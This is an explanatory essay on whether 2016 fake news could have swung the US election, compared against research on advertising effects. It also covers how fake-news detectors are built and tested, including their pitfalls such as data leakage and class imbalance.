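Campaigns choose where to advertise, so simply comparing places with many and few advertisements would be misleading. Spenkuch and Toniatti solved this problem by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets across the 2004, 2008 and 2012 elections. For example, Fayette and Shelby are neighbouring rural counties in Illinois with similar populations and incomes. Stations in Fayette's market, St. Louis, showed thousands of presidential advertisements in the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, while stations in Shelby's market showed fewer than 20. The researchers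 used viewing data to estimate how many advertisements people saw.

When the average adult saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin rose by about half a percentage point. A Democratic advertisement persuaded about 0.03% of its potential audience, and a Republican one about 0.01%. With these rates instead of 0.02%, each fake story would have had to be as persuasive as about 24 Democratic advertisements or 73 Republican ones for the stories to decide the election.

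Total turnout hardly changed, so Spenkuch and Toniatti looked at individual voting records near the borders. They found that about 20 extra pro-Democratic advertisements raised Democrats' turnout relative to Republicans' by nearly two percentage points, and concluded that advertising works largely by changing which party's supporters vote. Fake news readers were mostly Trump supporters already, so the most plausible way for the stories to have helped him is probably by bringing out supporters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

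Other experiments suggest that campaigns persuade almost nobody in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact changes whom Americans vote for, and found an average effect of zero. Kalla and Broockman's nine new experiments also averaged zero. Their evidence is strongest for mail, phone calls and visits. They call zero only their "best guess" for television and online advertising, in a passage that Mother Jones quoted.

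Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions to the average effect of zero. Campaigns could persuade people long before an election, but the effect faded. They could also persuade some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find the people who would respond. In one state, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman, a campaign group used early experiments to choose whom to visit and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than it would have with ordinary targeting. Some groups of voters can therefore be persuadable even when the average effect is zero, but the hoax producers were looking for clicks, not for those voters.

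The comparison fails if advertisements have no effect, because no number of them could then equal a decisive story. It also fails if advertisements work much better than Allcott and Gentzkow assumed. They cite a study by Gordon and Hartmann that implies a persuasion rate of 0.2% per advertisement, and an experiment in Texas by Gerber and colleagues that implies 0.8%. At the Texas rate, a story as persuasive as one advertisement would have been enough. But that experiment measured what people told interviewers within a week of seeing the advertisements, and the effect had almost disappeared a week or two later, so it is most relevant to hoaxes published just before the vote, such as the Denver Guardian's.

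*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, March 2026) reports an experiment that tested online advertising directly by removing political advertisements from users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election. Facebook users who kept the advertisements saw an average of 132 over that period. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, opinions of the candidates, political knowledge or polarisation.

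Allcott and colleagues write that their results rule out effects on Trump's vote of more than "0.027 percentage points", which would be tiny, but the units appear to be wrong. Their other calculations treat the same measure as votes per person, so 0.027 means 2.7 percentage points on the margin between the candidates. Trump won Wisconsin in 2016 by less than a third of that. The experiment is good evidence against large effects, but it doesn't rule out one big enough to decide a close state.

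The team also estimated how many net votes a party gained for every 1,000 of its presidential advertisements that users saw on Facebook. In the same unit, Allcott and Gentzkow's main estimate requires a little over seven net votes per 1,000 fake stories seen, which makes the different yardsticks easy to compare:

| Source of the estimate | Net votes per 1,000 advertisements seen | Advertisements needed to equal one decisive story |
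|---|---|---|
| Spenkuch and Toniatti, television, early version | 0.2 | 36 |
| Gordon and Hartmann, television | 2 | 4 |
| Gerber and colleagues, television, answers to a survey | 8 | 1 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, broad definition of presidential advertisements | 0.35 | 21 |
| Allcott and colleagues, Facebook, narrow definition | 0.93 | 8 |

Both Facebook estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with zero. Under the broad definition, the top of the 95% range is about 0.75 net votes per 1,000. Even at that value, a story would have had to be as persuasive as about ten advertisements to decide the election. Facebook advertisements are also a poor stand-in for hoaxes. Under the broad definition, 46% of the presidential advertisements people saw asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade, and most went to the party's own supporters.

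Research on factual claims offers a closer comparison and more support for the claim about 2016. Spenkuch and Toniatti cite an experiment with "alternative facts" during the 2017 French presidential campaign that found a persuasion rate of 10.8%, about 15 times what Allcott and Gentzkow's calculation requires. The experiment measured voting intentions immediately after people read the claims, which came from a well-known politician rather than an unfamiliar website. Allcott and colleagues also list a study of Facebook advertisements about the performance of local governments in Mexico. It estimated 23 net votes per 1,000 advertisements seen, with a standard error of 14, so the true figure could be zero. These results don't show that hoaxes were persuasive enough, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility on the grounds that ordinary campaign advertising has weak effects.

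### What "decisive" means in a close election

Suppose a candidate wins by 10,000 votes, and five separate things each gained the candidate 15,000. If any one of them had been missing, the candidate would have lost by 5,000, so all five were decisive. Together they gained the candidate 75,000 votes, but the margin was only 10,000 because other things lost the candidate votes. A cause can be decisive in this sense without being large or mattering more than the others.

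In the 2000 election, for example, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. His campaign had run twice as many advertisements there as Al Gore's. In Pavlus, *To Rally Your Base, Buy Air Time*, Spenkuch estimates that equal advertising would have cost Bush about 2% of the vote relative to Gore, and "we'd have had a different president." That estimate applies results from later elections to 2000, but the margin was so small that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were 100 times too high. The ballot design in a single county could also have decided the election.

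For the same reason, fake news could have been decisive in 2016 without being the main reason Trump won. Researchers have made serious cases for at least two other causes, both involving mostly true information.

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Cyberwar* (2018) that hacked emails helped Trump. Russian intelligence officers had stolen emails from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. WikiLeaks began publishing them on 7 October, within an hour of the release of a recording in which Trump boasted about groping women. Jamieson argues that the emails gave journalists a Clinton scandal to report alongside Trump's. They also contained passages from Clinton's paid speeches, which the moderators used for questions in the last two debates. In surveys that Jamieson analysed, people who watched those debates were more likely than others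 to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private. She concludes that Russian interference probably helped Trump enough to win, but accepts that nobody can prove it.

More than 60 million people watched each debate on television, which strengthens her argument. The two audiences add up to about 0.55 viewings per adult. For the debates alone to have decided the election, the break-even formula implies that the stolen passages would have had to win over about 0.9% of the viewers who weren't already voting for Trump each time. The hoaxes would have needed a similar rate. Her case is stronger if it includes the weeks of news coverage that the emails produced. Comparing viewers with non-viewers also introduces confounding, because people who watch three debates differ from people who watch none.

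In a December 2017 article for the Columbia Journalism Review, Duncan Watts and David Rothschild, then researchers at Microsoft, blamed mainstream coverage. They counted front-page stories in the New York Times and found that in six days the paper ran as many about Clinton's emails as about all policy issues combined in the last 69 days of the campaign. They argued that such coverage reached far more voters than fabricated stories did and shaped what people thought the election was about.

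In Allcott and Gentzkow's survey, about 43% of adults named cable or network television as their most important source of election news, compared with 14% for social media. Under the formula, the more reports people saw, the less persuasive each one had to be. If coverage of the emails meant that the average adult saw 25 more reports damaging to Clinton, each would have needed to be only about as persuasive as one television advertisement to change the result. But Watts and Rothschild measured what a newspaper printed and didn't test whether it changed votes. Their argument also depends on what would have replaced the coverage. An FBI investigation of a presidential candidate was real news, so a fair comparison is with fewer or more careful stories about the emails, which would still have done some damage.

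These causes also depended on one another. The Denver Guardian's hoax about a dead FBI agent made sense only to readers who had already heard about Clinton's emails, as nearly everyone had through the mainstream press. If the hoax changed votes only because of that coverage, removing either one would have prevented the same loss, so adding their effects together would count that loss twice.

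## Building a machine-learning detector

However persuasive the fake stories were, the claim about 2016 also requires a program that could have picked them out from everything else people were sharing, soon enough to matter. *Disinformation Detection* (Tompkins, 2018) describes the usual steps: collecting labelled examples, cleaning the text, converting it into numbers called features, setting some examples aside, training the classifier on the rest, and testing it on those set aside. Detectors differ mainly in where the features come from, which can be the story's wording, the site's record, other outlets' reports, the way people pass the story on, or documents that bear on the story's claims.

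### Choosing what to judge

The program can judge a single claim (the Pope has endorsed Trump), an article that makes the claim, the site that published the article, or how the article was shared. This choice determines which labels the builder needs, and labels are scarce. As when counting fake news, labelling whole sites is faster but less accurate than labelling individual claims.

The public data sets show how steep the trade-off is. Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, took BuzzFeed News' lists of 60 fake and 60 real popular election stories and removed opinion pieces and satire, which left 35 fake stories and 36 real ones. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines the ISOT collection, which has 44,898 articles. But the collection's genuine articles all come from Reuters and its fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged, so each label describes the publisher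 rather than the article. The LIAR collection has 12,836 short remarks from debates, interviews and posts, which PolitiFact's editors rated on a six-step scale. A program trained on these short remarks learns a different task from spotting hoax articles.

Tompkins considers the shortage of labelled data the biggest obstacle in the field, and adds that an article rarely contains only false claims. A detector running in October 2016 would also have been limited to labels that existed by then, so it could not have learned from the list BuzzFeed News published after the election.

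The builder should also keep all versions of a story together, either in the training examples or in the test examples. If the original Pope hoax is in the training examples and Ending the Fed's copy is in the test examples, the program can classify the copy correctly just by matching it to the original.

### Scoring the writing

Most early detectors used only the text, on the theory that people write fabricated stories differently from real ones. In the 2016 stories Horne and Adalı studied, the headlines differed most clearly. Fake headlines were longer and had more words in capitals and proper names, but fewer "stop words" such as "the" and "on". The fake articles were shorter and more repetitive than real ones and had fewer quotations. Horne and Adalı think the writers put the whole claim in the headline for people who would read only that.

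Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, turns such differences into a probability. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a starting value to get a score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then converts the score into a probability, so a score of zero gives 50%. The weights in this example are invented, but their signs follow Horne and Adalı's findings. The score starts at −1.0. Each word in capitals adds 0.8, each word that belongs to a name adds 0.4, and each stop word subtracts 0.6.

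One of the fake headlines in their data begins "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails". The calculation for those nine words is:

1. Three words are in capitals, which adds 2.4.
2. Two words are names ("NYPD" and "Hillary"), which adds 0.8.
3. One word is a stop word ("on"), which subtracts 0.6.
4. With the starting value, the score is −1.0 + 2.4 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.6.
5. The probability that the story is fake is 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)), or 83%.

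The same weights give these results for other headlines:

| Headline | Capitals | Names | Stop words | Score | Probability of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 83% |
| "FBI Reviews New Hillary Clinton Emails" | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| "Pope Francis Shocks World, Endorses Donald Trump for President" | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.0 | 50% |
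| "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare" | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.8 | 14% |

The last headline is a real one from the same study. The FBI headline is made up, but it would have been accurate in late October 2016, when the bureau was reviewing newly found emails. It still scores higher than the Pope hoax, because the program only measures how closely a headline resembles the fake ones in its training data.

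During training, the program starts with arbitrary weights and computes a probability for each labelled example. It subtracts this probability from the label (1 for fake, 0 for genuine) to get the error, then adds the error, multiplied by the feature and by a small step size, to each weight. Suppose the FBI headline is in the training data with the label "genuine", and the step size is 0.1. The error is 0 − 0.73 = −0.73. The weight for capitals drops from 0.80 to about 0.73, and the weight for names drops from 0.40 to about 0.18, because the headline contains three names. After many passes through the examples, the weights settle where the remaining errors roughly cancel out.

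Working detectors have far more than three features. Verma used 50,000 words and two-word phrases as features, with a multiplier that makes rare ones count for more. The multiplier for a word that appears in d of the N training articles is ln((1 + N)/(1 + d)) + 1. With 27,177 training articles, a word in half of them has a multiplier of 1.7, and a word in 99 of them has a multiplier of 6.6.

Because each word has a single weight, anyone can look up what the program has learned. In Verma's case, "said" and the days of the week pushed an article towards "genuine", while "video", "watch" and "Getty Images" pushed it towards "fake". These words reflect the habits of a news agency and of websites that embed pictures and clips, and have nothing to do with whether a story is true.

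Word counts treat "endorses" and "backs" as unrelated. Embeddings fix this by representing each word as a list of perhaps 200 or 300 numbers. A program works out these numbers from huge amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The builder can average the lists for all the words in an article and give the result to the same kind of classifier. But averaging discards word order, so "Pope endorses Trump" and "Trump endorses Pope" have the same average.

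Some detectors use features that depend less on vocabulary. *Fake News Early Detection* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2019) included grammar, sentiment and the similarity between a headline and its article. Fake stories matched their headlines less closely than real ones did. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (2019) added features of the web page, such as the number of advertisements, links and images. These seem useful for detecting hoaxes written to earn advertising money, though many real newspapers also run a lot of advertisements on their pages.

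A style detector can run as soon as an article appears, but it needs enough text. In *A Machine Learning Analysis of the Features in Deceptive and Credible News*, Sun (2019) gave classifiers only the first 30 words of each article, and the best did little better than guessing. With 90 words, the best did much better. But it also did better on topics that only the fake sites or only the credible ones had covered, so it may partly have been recognising topics rather than style.

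### Setting the threshold

The classifier estimates the probability that an article is fake, and somebody has to decide how high that probability must be before the program flags the article. The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly flagging a genuine article does four times as much harm as missing a fake one, the program should flag an article only when the probability is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Of the four headlines above, it would then flag only the "bombshell". If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the program also flags the accurate report about the FBI.

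This reasoning works only if the mix of fake and genuine articles is like the one in the training data, because otherwise the probabilities are wrong. Builders often train on roughly equal numbers of fake and genuine articles so that the program has plenty of each to learn from. If just 1% of the articles it checks in use are fake, the odds must be divided by 99. The odds that the "bombshell" headline is fake then fall from about 5 to 1 in favour to about 20 to 1 against, a probability of about 5%. Without this correction, the program will flag far too many genuine articles.

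### Rating the site

A detector can also judge the publisher instead of the story. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* that a program can then flag a likely fake as soon as it appears by looking up its source. Sites on a list such as OpenSources can be looked up without machine learning, which is needed for sites that nobody has rated yet.

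Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, trained a classifier on 1,066 sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They grouped the ratings for factual accuracy into low (256 sites), mixed (268) and high (542), then gathered five kinds of information about each site:

- **Articles:** between 10 and 100 from each site, with 141 measurements of style, sentiment, complexity and bias averaged over all of them
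- **Wikipedia:** whether the site has a page there, and the words on it
- **Twitter:** whether the site has an account, how old it is, whether Twitter has verified it, and whether it links back to the site
- **Web address:** its length, any digits and hyphens, and endings such as ".com.co" that imitate ".com"
- **Traffic:** the site's worldwide rank by number of visits

The address feature suits hoax sites like abcnews.com.co, which posed as ABC News. But the articles were the most useful source, followed by Wikipedia, and the traffic rank added nothing. The full system classified 65% of sites correctly, compared with 51% for labeling every site "high".

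Part of what the classifier learned from Wikipedia was what people had already discovered about a site, such as that it published hoaxes. The method therefore works best on publishers that have been around for a while. Ending the Fed ran one popular hoax after another in autumn 2016, so a program that sampled its articles would soon have had plenty of evidence. The Denver Guardian had no such record, and its web address looked ordinary. The lack of a Wikipedia page would have counted against it, but many honest small-town papers don't have one either.

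Ahmed, Hinkelmann and Corradini (2019), in *Combining Machine Learning with Knowledge Engineering to detect Fake News*, suggest also checking where a story comes from, since a report about Clinton that originates in Russia deserves more suspicion than one from the place it describes. This check might have helped with the sites in Veles, but it would have missed Coler and Horner, who were writing about American politics from the United States.

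### Comparing the story with other reports

Journalists check a surprising report by seeing what others say about it. Stance detection automates part of that by working out whether one text agrees with another. It was the task in the 2017 Fake News Challenge, a public competition with 50 teams. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (Hanselowski, PVS and colleagues, 2018) describes the task in detail. The program received a headline and the body of an article, often from different stories, and had to choose one of four labels.

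One headline in the data said that hundreds of Palestinians had fled floods in Gaza as Israel opened dams. An article that reported this as fact was labeled "agree". One that reported both the accusation and Israel's denial was labeled "discuss", and one that led with the denial, saying there were no dams in southern Israel, was labeled "disagree". An article about Apple was labeled "unrelated".

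Riedel, Augenstein and colleagues (2017), in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge*, took third place with a system that fits in a few lines:

1. Count how often each of the 5,000 most common words appears in the headline.
2. Do the same for the article.
3. Compute one number for how similar the two texts are.
4. Feed these 10,001 numbers into a small neural network, which gives each of the four labels a score.
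5. Choose the label with the highest score.

The similarity number is the cosine between the two lists of word counts, with extra weight given to rarer words. It is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. An article that repeats a hoax can get the same number as one that denies it. For example, a headline might be reduced to the words "pope", "endorse" and "trump", an article repeating the hoax to "pope", "endorse", "trump" and "president", and an article denying it to "pope", "deny", "endorse" and "trump". Without the extra weight for rarer words, each article's cosine with the headline is 3/(√3 × √4), or 0.87. The network therefore has to learn the difference from words like "deny".

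The system rarely recognized disagreement. Of the 697 test pairs labeled "disagree", it got 46 right, and it labeled 356 of the others "discuss" and 179 "agree". Hanselowski and colleagues found the same weakness in the other leading entries. The programs relied on shared vocabulary and on cue words such as "hoax", so they missed denials in less obvious language. Disagreement was also rare, at 2% of all pairs, and the competition's scoring gave teams little reason to work on it. A program that identified every unrelated pair and labeled everything else "discuss" would have outscored the winner.

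People also found the task hard. Five human annotators labelled 200 pairs and agreed well on which texts were unrelated, but poorly on the other three labels.

Even with a perfect stance detector, the stances still have to be combined into a verdict, usually by giving more weight to outlets with a good record. The method also needs other reports to compare. In a hoax's first hours there may be none, or only copies on other hoax sites, all of which agree. The clearest sign that the Pope story was false was probably that no major newspaper had it. A program that compares pairs of texts can't use that lack of coverage unless the builder adds a rule about how much coverage a true story of that size would attract.

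### Following the shares

The remaining signals come from the people who pass a story on. In 2011, Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete built one of the first such systems to judge the credibility of news on Twitter. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2011 classifier used features of the tweets (sentiment, hashtags, links), the accounts (such as account age), the topic, and the tree of retweets.

A much blunter method treats every user as a feature. *Identifying Fake News from Twitter Sharing Data* (2019) did this with logistic regression, which gave each account a positive weight if it tended to share reputable news and a negative weight if it tended to share disreputable news. A new story's score then depends on who has shared it so far. This should work well when the same people repeatedly share hoaxes, as on Twitter in 2016, where a tiny fraction of users shared most of the links to fake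 news sites. The method can't use shares from accounts that weren't in its training data.

In *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*, Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) let a neural network find the useful patterns itself. They took 1,084 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, found web pages making or denying those claims, and collected the roughly 159,000 cascades in which Twitter users had shared those pages between 2013 and 2018.

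The network works on a map of the tweets about one story. Each tweet is a point with a list of numbers describing it and its author. A line joins two tweets if one author follows the other or if the story seems to have passed between them. The researchers estimated the story's path by assuming that each user got it from the most recent earlier sharer they followed or, if they followed none, from the earlier sharer with the most followers.

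The network then replaces each tweet's numbers with a weighted blend of those numbers and its neighbours'. After two rounds of blending, a tweet's numbers also reflect accounts two steps away. The network averages the numbers over the whole map and turns the average into a probability. Training adjusts the weights in the blend, much as it does in logistic regression.

The two most important groups of features were users' profiles and a group that combined users' connections with the story's spread. This is compatible with Juul and Ugander's finding that true and false cascades of the same size have nearly the same shape, because the second group includes follower counts, replies and retweet timing as well as shape. When Monti and colleagues scored users by the share of true and false stories they had passed on, the reliable and unreliable users formed two fairly separate communities. Much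 of what the network learned may have been how to recognize which community a story was moving through.

Spread-based detectors don't depend on wording, so they could work in any language, and a hoaxer can rewrite a headline much more easily than change who shares it. But they need a lot of sharing, and the average cascade in this data had fewer than three tweets. To judge single cascades, the researchers kept only those with at least six tweets, about 4% of the total. They overcame the shortage of tweets by pooling all the cascades for a story, about 141 on average.

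Researchers have not yet explained well how false stories differ from true ones in this kind of data. Cai (2026) writes in *Spectral Analysis of Fake News Propagation* that existing methods have mainly used ad hoc features of the cascades and that the field still lacks a unified view of their patterns.

### Checking the claim against evidence

None of the methods so far checks whether the Pope endorsed anyone. To do that, a program needs a source of facts, such as a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, like (Donald Trump, profession, president). The program puts the news story's claim in the same form, (Pope Francis, endorsed, Donald Trump), and checks whether the graph contains it or whether other facts in the graph make it likely.

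Zhou and colleagues list three difficulties with checking news against a knowledge graph. Knowledge graphs are far from complete, so a claim missing from one isn't necessarily false. News is recent, so the graph may not include it yet. A mismatch between a story and the graph can show that the story is wrong, but not that anyone made it up on purpose.

A program can instead search ordinary documents for evidence. The FEVER collection, which researchers released in 2018, pairs short claims with sentences from Wikipedia. The program has to find the right pages, pick out the relevant sentences, and decide whether they support the claim, refute it or leave it open. A mistake at any stage can make the verdict wrong. Wikipedia would also have been little use against an invented murder of an FBI agent, because it doesn't list every living agent. A human checker would call the police or look for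 the newspaper's office.

### From text classifiers to models that search

Language models have changed this work in three steps. The earliest systems were text classifiers built on a transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, that had already learned from a large body of general text by predicting missing words. Builders then "fine-tuned" the transformer, training it a little further on labelled news. *Taking a Stance on Fake News* (2019) used such a model on the Fake News Challenge data. Unlike an average of embeddings, a transformer takes account of word order, so it may be able to identify who is denying what.

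These systems are now old, but researchers still use them for comparison. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer with about 66 million parameters, on two passes through the ISOT collection's training articles. It still learned from the same labels as the word-count classifier. If every genuine article comes from Reuters, a more capable model can simply get better at recognising Reuters articles.

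With larger models, builders can write instructions instead of training the model, so they need far fewer labels. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) turned the criteria that professional fact-checkers apply to news outlets into questions, put them to several language models, and combined the answers into a rating of each outlet. This predicted factuality and political bias considerably better than strong earlier methods. It does the same job as Baly and colleagues' classifier, but the models' general knowledge replaces most of the hand-picked features. That knowledge is presumably thin for obscure outlets, and it can't include a site that opened last week.

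The newest systems look things up. Given the headline about the Pope, a language model with access to a search engine can proceed roughly like this:

1. It restates the headline as a claim that evidence could settle: Pope Francis has publicly endorsed Donald Trump.
2. It searches for a statement from the Vatican, for agency reports and for earlier fact-checks.
3. It opens the results and notes which ones support the claim, which contradict it, and which merely copy one another.
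4. If the evidence is thin or conflicting, it searches again with different words.
5. It gives a verdict with its reasons and links, so that a person can check them.

This procedure combines evidence, stance and source in one system. It can also count a lack of news coverage as evidence against a story, because a capable model can infer that a real papal endorsement would be widely reported. Unlike a bare score such as 83%, its output gives an editor reasons to examine and dispute.

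Checking stories by searching the web has weaknesses too. The model may argue fluently from unreliable pages, especially when a dozen hoax sites have copied the same story and nobody has yet denied it. Running several searches for every new link would also take far more computing than adding up word weights, so a large platform would probably use a simpler classifier to choose which stories to search for. When the search finds a fact-check, the program is mostly repeating a human verdict, which is useful but still depends on somebody having done the checking.

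Testing such a system on famous hoaxes also makes it easy to overrate. A 2026 model will recognise the Pope story at once because it has learned from ten years of articles about it. A fair test for 2016 would restrict both the model and its searches to material from before the story appeared. People building detectors that year had no transformers, so they worked with word counts, embeddings, hand-made features of cascades, and lists of sites.

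### False text and machine-written text

Detecting false stories is different from detecting machine-written text, though people sometimes confuse the two. A detector of machine-written text estimates whether a language model produced an article. This doesn't establish whether the article is true, because a language model can accurately summarize an election result and a person can make up a story about a murder.

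People wrote the hoaxes of 2016, so a perfect detector of machine-written text would have passed every one of them.

Language models make fake news harder to detect by style. A hoaxer can now ask one for a story written like a news agency report, with "said" and the day of the week, which removes much of the signal a word-count classifier relies on. Legitimate publishers also use these models for accurate articles. A publisher's record and the evidence for a story's claim are harder to disguise than its style.

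### What a detector can know, and when

The methods differ most in how soon they can give an answer:

| Time | New information | Methods it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| At publication | Headline, text, page layout, web address, the site's past articles | Style and source; evidence, if documents already bear on the claim |
| After about an hour | The accounts that shared it first, early retweets and replies | Spread, with low confidence |
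| After about a day | Most of the first wave of sharing, other outlets' reports, perhaps a denial or a fact-check | Spread, stance and evidence |

Monti and colleagues measured how much waiting improves detection by training separate networks on data cut off at different times after a story's first tweet. Performance improved most in the first hour, when data on the story's spread first became available. After about two hours, the network gave a random false story a higher score than a random true one more than 90% of the time. Performance levelled off after about 15 hours.

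Most of the first day's tweets about a story appeared before the detector could give its best verdict, which took 15 hours. On average, 68% had appeared within seven hours and 86% within 15. A platform that blocked the story completely after 15 hours would therefore have stopped at most 14% of that day's tweets, and one that blocked it after seven hours would have stopped at most 32%. These figures are for tweets, not views, and stories may have spread at a different speed on Facebook, where the biggest hoaxes circulated and where outsiders can't see most of the sharing.

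Early detection is harder because the evidence that would show whether a story is true often doesn't exist yet, and better software only partly solves this. The Vatican may not have issued a denial, or no one may have called the Denver police, and the accounts whose sharing would suggest a hoax haven't shared the story. At publication, the program has only the wording and the source, which are better evidence of who wrote the story than of whether it is true. A builder can set a low threshold for flagging stories and accept many false alarms, or set a high one and miss most new hoaxes until more information arrives.

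A program can match copies of a debunked story, such as Ending the Fed's version of the Pope hoax, as soon as they are published. New claims on new sites a few days before people vote are harder to detect.

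## Checking whether a detector works

Many papers report detectors that classify more than 90% of articles correctly. Most of these scores are accurate for the articles the researchers had, but they may not hold in a live feed. Fake stories are far rarer there than in a test collection, and many come from sites, or concern events, that didn't exist when the detector was trained.

### Accuracy and the mix of articles

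A detector can score high accuracy because most of the test articles are fake. *Development of Fake News Model Using Machine Learning through Natural Language Processing* (Ahmed, Hinkelmann and Corradini, 2022) reports 93% accuracy for its best classifier. The paper's main collection has 15,115 fake articles and 1,846 genuine ones, so a program that called every article fake would be right about 89% of them. The other two classifiers scored 85% and 84%, which is worse than that program would do if the test articles had the same mix.

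The same problem arises when most articles are genuine. Tompkins describes a classifier with 75.4% accuracy on a collection in which fewer than 5% of the articles were fake. A classifier that labeled every article genuine would have been over 95% accurate.

Researchers therefore often report two other measures. F1 combines precision and the detection rate into a number between 0 and 1, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), which is low if either of them is low. AUC is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen fake article a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so random guessing gets 0.5. Both are better than accuracy when one kind of article far outnumbers the other, but neither corrects for a test that reveals the right labels to the program.

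### Data leakage

Leakage means that a program can use clues in the test that it won't have in real use. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) gives an extreme example. A classifier that saw only the first three digits of each tweet's ID number matched the best published results on Twitter16, a popular collection. Those digits show roughly when someone posted the tweet. Presumably the true and false stories in the collection came from different periods, so the date was enough to tell them apart.

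The publisher's habits are a more common giveaway, as with the Reuters articles in the ISOT collection. Deleting the agency's name doesn't fix this, because house style remains in small details, such as the New York Times's custom of calling the president "Mr." A developer can check for this problem by listing the words with the largest weights, as Verma did, but testing the program on publishers absent from its training data is more reliable.

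Builders can also accidentally reveal the answers to a detector. The LIAR collection of short political statements records how many false statements each speaker has made. Wang (2017) warns in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* that this count includes the statement the detector is supposed to judge, so anyone using the count has to subtract that statement first.

Sun split the articles at random into training and test sets, so the same 30 websites could supply both. The classifier scored 83% on the first test. Sun then examined the errors, rechecked the test articles and replaced 34 of them as irrelevant or wrongly labelled, after which accuracy rose to 87%. Each replacement may have been justified, but a test set edited by the classifier's builder after seeing its mistakes is no longer a reliable measure of how it would do on unseen articles. The 83% is the safer figure, though it applies only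 to those 30 sites.

### New sites and later dates

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*, measured how much the choice of test affects a classifier's results. They sought the code for 17 published classifiers and obtained usable code for five. Three of these judged an article's text, and two relied mainly on how people shared it. They tested all five on 231,600 articles from 1,390 sites that people had linked to in tweets about Trump or Clinton, and tested the three text classifiers on another 304,100 articles from 130 sites in 2018. Before training, they deleted the names of news sites from the text.

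They then split the articles in three ways:

- **At random**, with four-fifths for training and one-fifth for testing, as most papers do
- **By date**, with training articles from before a given day and test articles from after it
- **By site**, with 90% of the sites for training and the other 10% for testing

The word-count system by Riedel and colleagues, retrained to spot fake news, had an AUC of 0.97 on the 2018 articles with a random split, but only 0.72 on sites that were not in its training data. The AUC of a classifier that measured only style and complexity fell less, from 0.80 to 0.73 on the 2016 articles, and was 0.82 on articles from later dates. Its random-split AUC was lower, probably because it could memorise fewer quirks of individual sites.

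The 2016 election also seems to have been a hard case for detectors. With random splits, one text classifier had an AUC of 0.96 on the 2018 articles but only 0.78 on the 2016 ones. Bozarth and Budak suggest that the 2016 articles were more alike, since nearly all of them were about the same two candidates. When they tested the classifiers on 2016 articles from sites that weren't in the training data, the best F1 was 0.42. For example, a detector that caught 60% of the fake articles would get that score if about two-thirds of its flags were wrong.

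Detectors can also become less accurate as the news changes. The two text classifiers that relied most on particular words did worse when tested on articles published after their training articles than when the articles were split at random. The classifier that looked only at who shared an article had a false-positive rate about 10 percentage points higher in the days after a scandal, perhaps because people briefly shared different things. Four of the five classifiers were more likely to flag a credible site's article if it was about a scandal than if it was about policy or the election itself. In October 2016, when there was a new scandal every week or two, such a detector would have wrongly flagged more credible articles just when people were reading the most about the candidates.

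All these results depend on one list of sites, because Bozarth and Budak gave each article the label that Media Bias/Fact Check had given its publisher. Bozarth and colleagues had already found that such lists often disagree, so a classifier may partly be learning one organisation's opinions. Bozarth and Budak recommend testing the same classifier against a different list, where its performance would drop if this were happening. Labelling by site can also cause correct classifications to be counted as errors. Their classifiers often classified election stories from fake news sites as genuine, but many of those stories may have been accurate reports of polls.

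Tests on old articles cannot measure how fake news writers will respond to a detector. More than 30% of the fake news sites in the 2016 data had since shut down, and Bozarth and Budak cite reports that owners of blacklisted sites were setting up new ones for 2020. If writers adapted, the detector would catch a smaller share of fake news after launch, while its score on the original test set stayed the same. To notice the drop, a platform has to keep checking random samples of the articles its detector did not flag.

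### Writing style and short claims

*A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) tested whether false articles have a distinctive style. BuzzFeed journalists had checked everything that nine publishers posted on Facebook on seven weekdays in September 2016. Three of the publishers were mainstream, three strongly left-wing and three strongly right-wing. The researchers recovered 1,627 of the articles and always tested their classifiers on publishers that were not in the training data.

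The first task was to separate strongly partisan ("hyperpartisan") articles from mainstream ones. The classifier identified 89% of the partisan articles with a precision of 69%, for an F1 of 0.78. Left-wing and right-wing articles were similar enough in style that a version trained without any left-wing examples still classified 74% of the left-wing articles as partisan. But the full classifier was far from ready for use, because it also flagged 38% of the mainstream articles.

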